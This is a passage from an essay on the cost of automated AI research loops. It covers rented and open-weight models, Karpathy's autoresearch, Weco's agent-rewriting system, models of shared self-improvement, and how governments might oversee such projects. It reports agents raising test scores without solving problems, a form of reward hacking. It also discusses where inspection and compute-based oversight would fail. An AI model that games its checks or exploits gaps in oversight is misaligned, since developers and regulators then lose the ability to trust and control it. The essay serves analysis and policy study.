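A smaller project can rent some of the best models in the world, but only after a delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies use new systems internally first, so a renter is behind by however long the seller waits to release them. The seller also keeps the weights, so a renter can write better tools around the model or train a different model with its help, but cannot rebuild the model that does its research.

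A small project may also lack permission to train a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5. According to its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on some AI-development work, for example by modifying prompts, and users would not be able to see this. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. A small project trying to run the loop could well be among those organisations, and it might then pay to test poor suggestions without knowing that the model could have made better ones.

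### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model comes with no such supervision, and running one is fairly cheap. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Five eight-chip machines would hold the weights and leave some room for the text the model is working on. These 40 chips could run many copies of the model at once and, at $3 per chip-hour, would cost about $2,900 a day, or $1 million a year.

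A project with $45 million a year could rent about 1,700 chips, a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would need half a million tokens for a day's work, so OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. By the same method, the smaller project could run about 20,000. This estimate is far higher than 55 because it assumes that the AI is much better than today's agents and costs no more to run.

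Even then, the project would have very few chips for experiments. If it used half its chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, they would have to share the other 850 for their experiments. A leading company could give each of its human researchers 2,000 chips.

Training a successor would require the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 that scores slightly below GPT-5. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 4 million chip-hours and costs $12 million. The project's 1,700 chips could finish it in about 100 days if they did nothing else. If experiments and other research cost 3.4 times as much as the final run, as they did at MiniMax, the total would be about $53 million. Many companies and governments could afford that, but the resulting model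 would be no better than one that already trailed the leading models in January 2026.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026, compared with three months in an October 2025 study. Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. These tests cover different skills, so they do not establish that the overall gap has grown.

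The models are useful despite the lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

But a few months may matter more in this loop than in ordinary use. The four-month lag equaled eight points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's staff thought that 16 points of progress had made them four times as productive. If the benefit was spread evenly, a project eight points behind would be only twice as productive as before. If it all came from the last eight points, the project would have gained nothing yet. If the leaders began to progress twice as fast, a four-month lag would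 equal 16 points.

### Copying published methods

Some improvements cost almost nothing to copy. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) is free software for training a small language model. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat can train a model to the same level in about two hours on eight chips, for $48. Many of its ideas come from modded-nanoGPT, another public project. In March 2026, switching to a dataset NVIDIA had published cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

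A project that only copies published methods can't use what the leading companies keep secret, and it gains little from methods that only help at a large scale. Nobody has measured how far behind the leaders such a project would be, but it would probably be further behind than the developers of open-weight models. Those developers are some months behind, even though they also do their own research and in at least one case have trained on a leader's output.

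### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Karpathy also tested whether an AI agent could find such improvements itself, using a system he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent worked for two days on a 630-line program that trained a small language model. It changed the code, trained the model, kept the changes that helped and repeated the process. In 700 experiments, it found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, which then trained 11 percent faster.

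At $3 an hour, two days of chip time would cost $144 for one chip or about $1,150 for a machine with eight, plus the cost of running the agent. Even on the larger machine, each experiment would have used less than $2 of chip time. The agent's success rate was only about one in 35, but a project can afford hundreds of failures at this scale, which it could not do if each test cost $1 million.

According to Apidog, a software company, autoresearch later cut nanochat's training time from 2.02 hours to 1.65. This 18 percent reduction is impressive for an automated search, though switching to NVIDIA's dataset had saved 27 percent. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning models. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

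The agent ran on a large language model and improved the training of a small one, which Karpathy compares to a kindergartener, so none of the gain fed back into the model doing the research. He expects every leading laboratory to apply the method to its own models, with many agents tuning small models and moving the best ideas to larger and larger ones. He calls this "just engineering", but a small project would struggle to pay for the larger tests.

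### An agent that rewrites agents

Weco, a start-up that raised $8 million in 2025 according to AI Engineer, came closer to a loop in July 2026 with a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner agent that tries to improve programs for a set of AI research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system grades it on hidden data. Every version of the inner agent gets the same dollar budget per task for its tokens and for running its programs. A new version replaces the old one only if it gets a better grade.

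The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The starting agent was deliberately simple, so about three fifths of the gain was catching up with the human design. The final version also matched or beat the human design on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate at which agents raised their scores without solving the problem fell from 55 to 32 percent.

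All the improvements were in the harness, the code around a model that controls what it reads and what it tries next. The models, Gemini 3 Flash in the inner agent and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one, stayed the same. One change replaced the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary, which made the text sent to the model 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. This saves money on every call, so a small project can get more research from the same rented model.

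The outer agent's harness didn't change in the main run either, so a better inner agent did not make the next rewrite better. Weco tested that link separately in six 50-step runs, three with an improved agent in charge of the rewriting and three with the human-designed agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to say that it was the better improver.

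They say that a firmer answer would be "prohibitively costly" because it would take more runs and more testing of the resulting agents. Grading each new agent already cost much more than having the outer agent write it. Even a project that changes only the harness and trains no successor can be unable to afford the experiments needed to find out whether the loop is working.

Better-funded start-ups are also trying. According to Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Recursive Superintelligence launched with $650 million. It has since agreed to a multi-year, $410 million computing deal with Amazon. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every four days. Amazon reports that Recursive's automated system has beaten a record that people took two years to set. It also says that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", though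 Amazon isn't neutral because it sells computing power.

Methods that need less computing may help smaller projects. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes work by the University of Cambridge with NVIDIA and the company Flower Labs on agents that rewrite their own code. Such agents tend to stop improving once they have learned everything a fixed set of tests can measure. The team's method aims to get past this limit and may also offer a way to reduce the computing needed.

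### When projects improve one another

Small projects can contribute to the loop without running all of it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a field in which one project's improvements also speed up research at others. For a single project, he divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, gains grow from one round to the next, much as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

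Suppose there are two identical projects, each with a loop that has a strength of 0.6, so that alone its gains would die out. Now suppose that they share their work, so that each gain of 1 percent also adds 0.5 percent at the other project. The strength of the loop across both projects is:

0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

A 1 percent gain at one project leads to gains totaling 1.1 percent in the next round and 1.21 percent in the round after, so the field amplifies its own gains even though neither project does so alone. When projects differ, Burtsev puts all these effects in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue in place of the factor of 1.1.

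He also simulated three imaginary fields, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are points halfway and four fifths of the way to the limit of current methods:

| Field | Research effort | Delay before a gain helps research | Time to AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Open field | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
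| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |

The open field reaches both points sooner, even though each of its projects puts in less effort than the closed laboratories do and none can sustain acceleration alone at the start. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. The model may also exaggerate the benefit of sharing, because in it one project's discoveries help another without using up any of the easy ideas the other could have found. Projects looking for the same improvements would gain less from each other.

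The larger problem is that the leaders have good reasons not to share. They gain less from an advance when others copy it, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it might help competitors move faster. If the leaders read everything that smaller projects publish and give nothing back, there is no loop between them. In the example, suppose only one project shares, and that project makes a gain of 1 percent. Later gains across both projects total 1.1 percent, then 0.96 percent, then 0.76 percent, and keep shrinking. The secretive project benefits for a while, but the field does not become self-amplifying.

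A leading company that keeps its methods secret still gives other researchers a better tool when it sells access to a better model. Open-weight releases do the same and also let others modify the model. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so it isn't known whether the real field is closer to Burtsev's open field or his closed one.

### From software to chip factories

So far the loop has involved only software. If software alone is too weak to sustain acceleration, AI might still do so by improving chips as well, but a project would then need much more than a model and some rented computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the possibilities as follows:

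| Type | What AI must automate | Slowest step | Rough chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a new model, in months | 50% |
| AI technology | AI research and chip design | Bringing new designs into factories and making the chips, in many months | 75% |
| Full stack | All of this and the work of building and running chip factories | Building factories, in years | 90% |

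These chances apply once AI has automated the work in question, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. Acceleration becomes more likely as AI improves more of the supply chain, but taking part also becomes more expensive. A start-up could conceivably use AI to design a better chip, but it would need a manufacturer to make the chip and would have to wait many months for it. The start-up would need robots, mines and factories for a full-stack explosion, and a single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

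Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. An explosion that also included chip technology would involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are part of the chip supply chain. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely across industry, and might give a large role to China and the Gulf states. The added participants would be large manufacturers and governments, so a small project has its best chance if software improvements alone can sustain the loop.

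### What the cost means for oversight

The number of projects that can afford the loop affects what kind of rules could work. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on the automation of AI research. The reports could cover how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which many of the cost estimates above leave out. Governments could also require independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside companies, much as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

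If only a few companies can pay for the loop, a government could inspect each of them closely. Chan and colleagues also suggest limits on how far AI capabilities may rise in a given period, and closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular jobs. These measures suit projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips, because data centres that large are hard to hide and have owners a government can hold responsible.

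Inspectors could not do the same for thousands of projects that each rent 40 chips. If Byrnes is right that one graphics card may be enough, inspectors could not even find the projects. A government would have to act earlier, for example by requiring tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. It would also have to rely more on preparing for the results, which Chan and colleagues recommend in any case. Their recommendations include emergency plans and better medical defences against biological attacks.

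They think the strictest duties make most sense for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above a fixed level. The choice between these tests becomes important as the technology spreads. A rule for the frontier would always cover a handful of companies, but it would not cover a follower that reached a dangerous level a few months later. A rule that set the level at today's frontier would probably cover the best open-weight models within four to seven months, and then apply to anyone who downloaded one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Regulators would soon have to raise the threshold, exempt small users or find a way to supervise a very large number of people.

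A rule could instead depend on how much computing power a project uses for automated research. It would exempt experiments like Karpathy's, and probably Weco's, while covering companies that can test ideas at scale and train strong successors. The evidence supports such a limit for now, because projects with small budgets have improved small models and harnesses but not the models that do their research. The limit would need to fall as methods became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to drop to about 3,000 after five years to cover the same work.

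A rule applied to each project separately could miss the acceleration Burtsev describes, in which the field as a whole is above the threshold even though no single project is. He suggests measuring how strongly improvements at one organisation speed up research at others. Regulators could not do this from company reports alone. They would also need to track how quickly other organisations adopt published methods and open-weight models.
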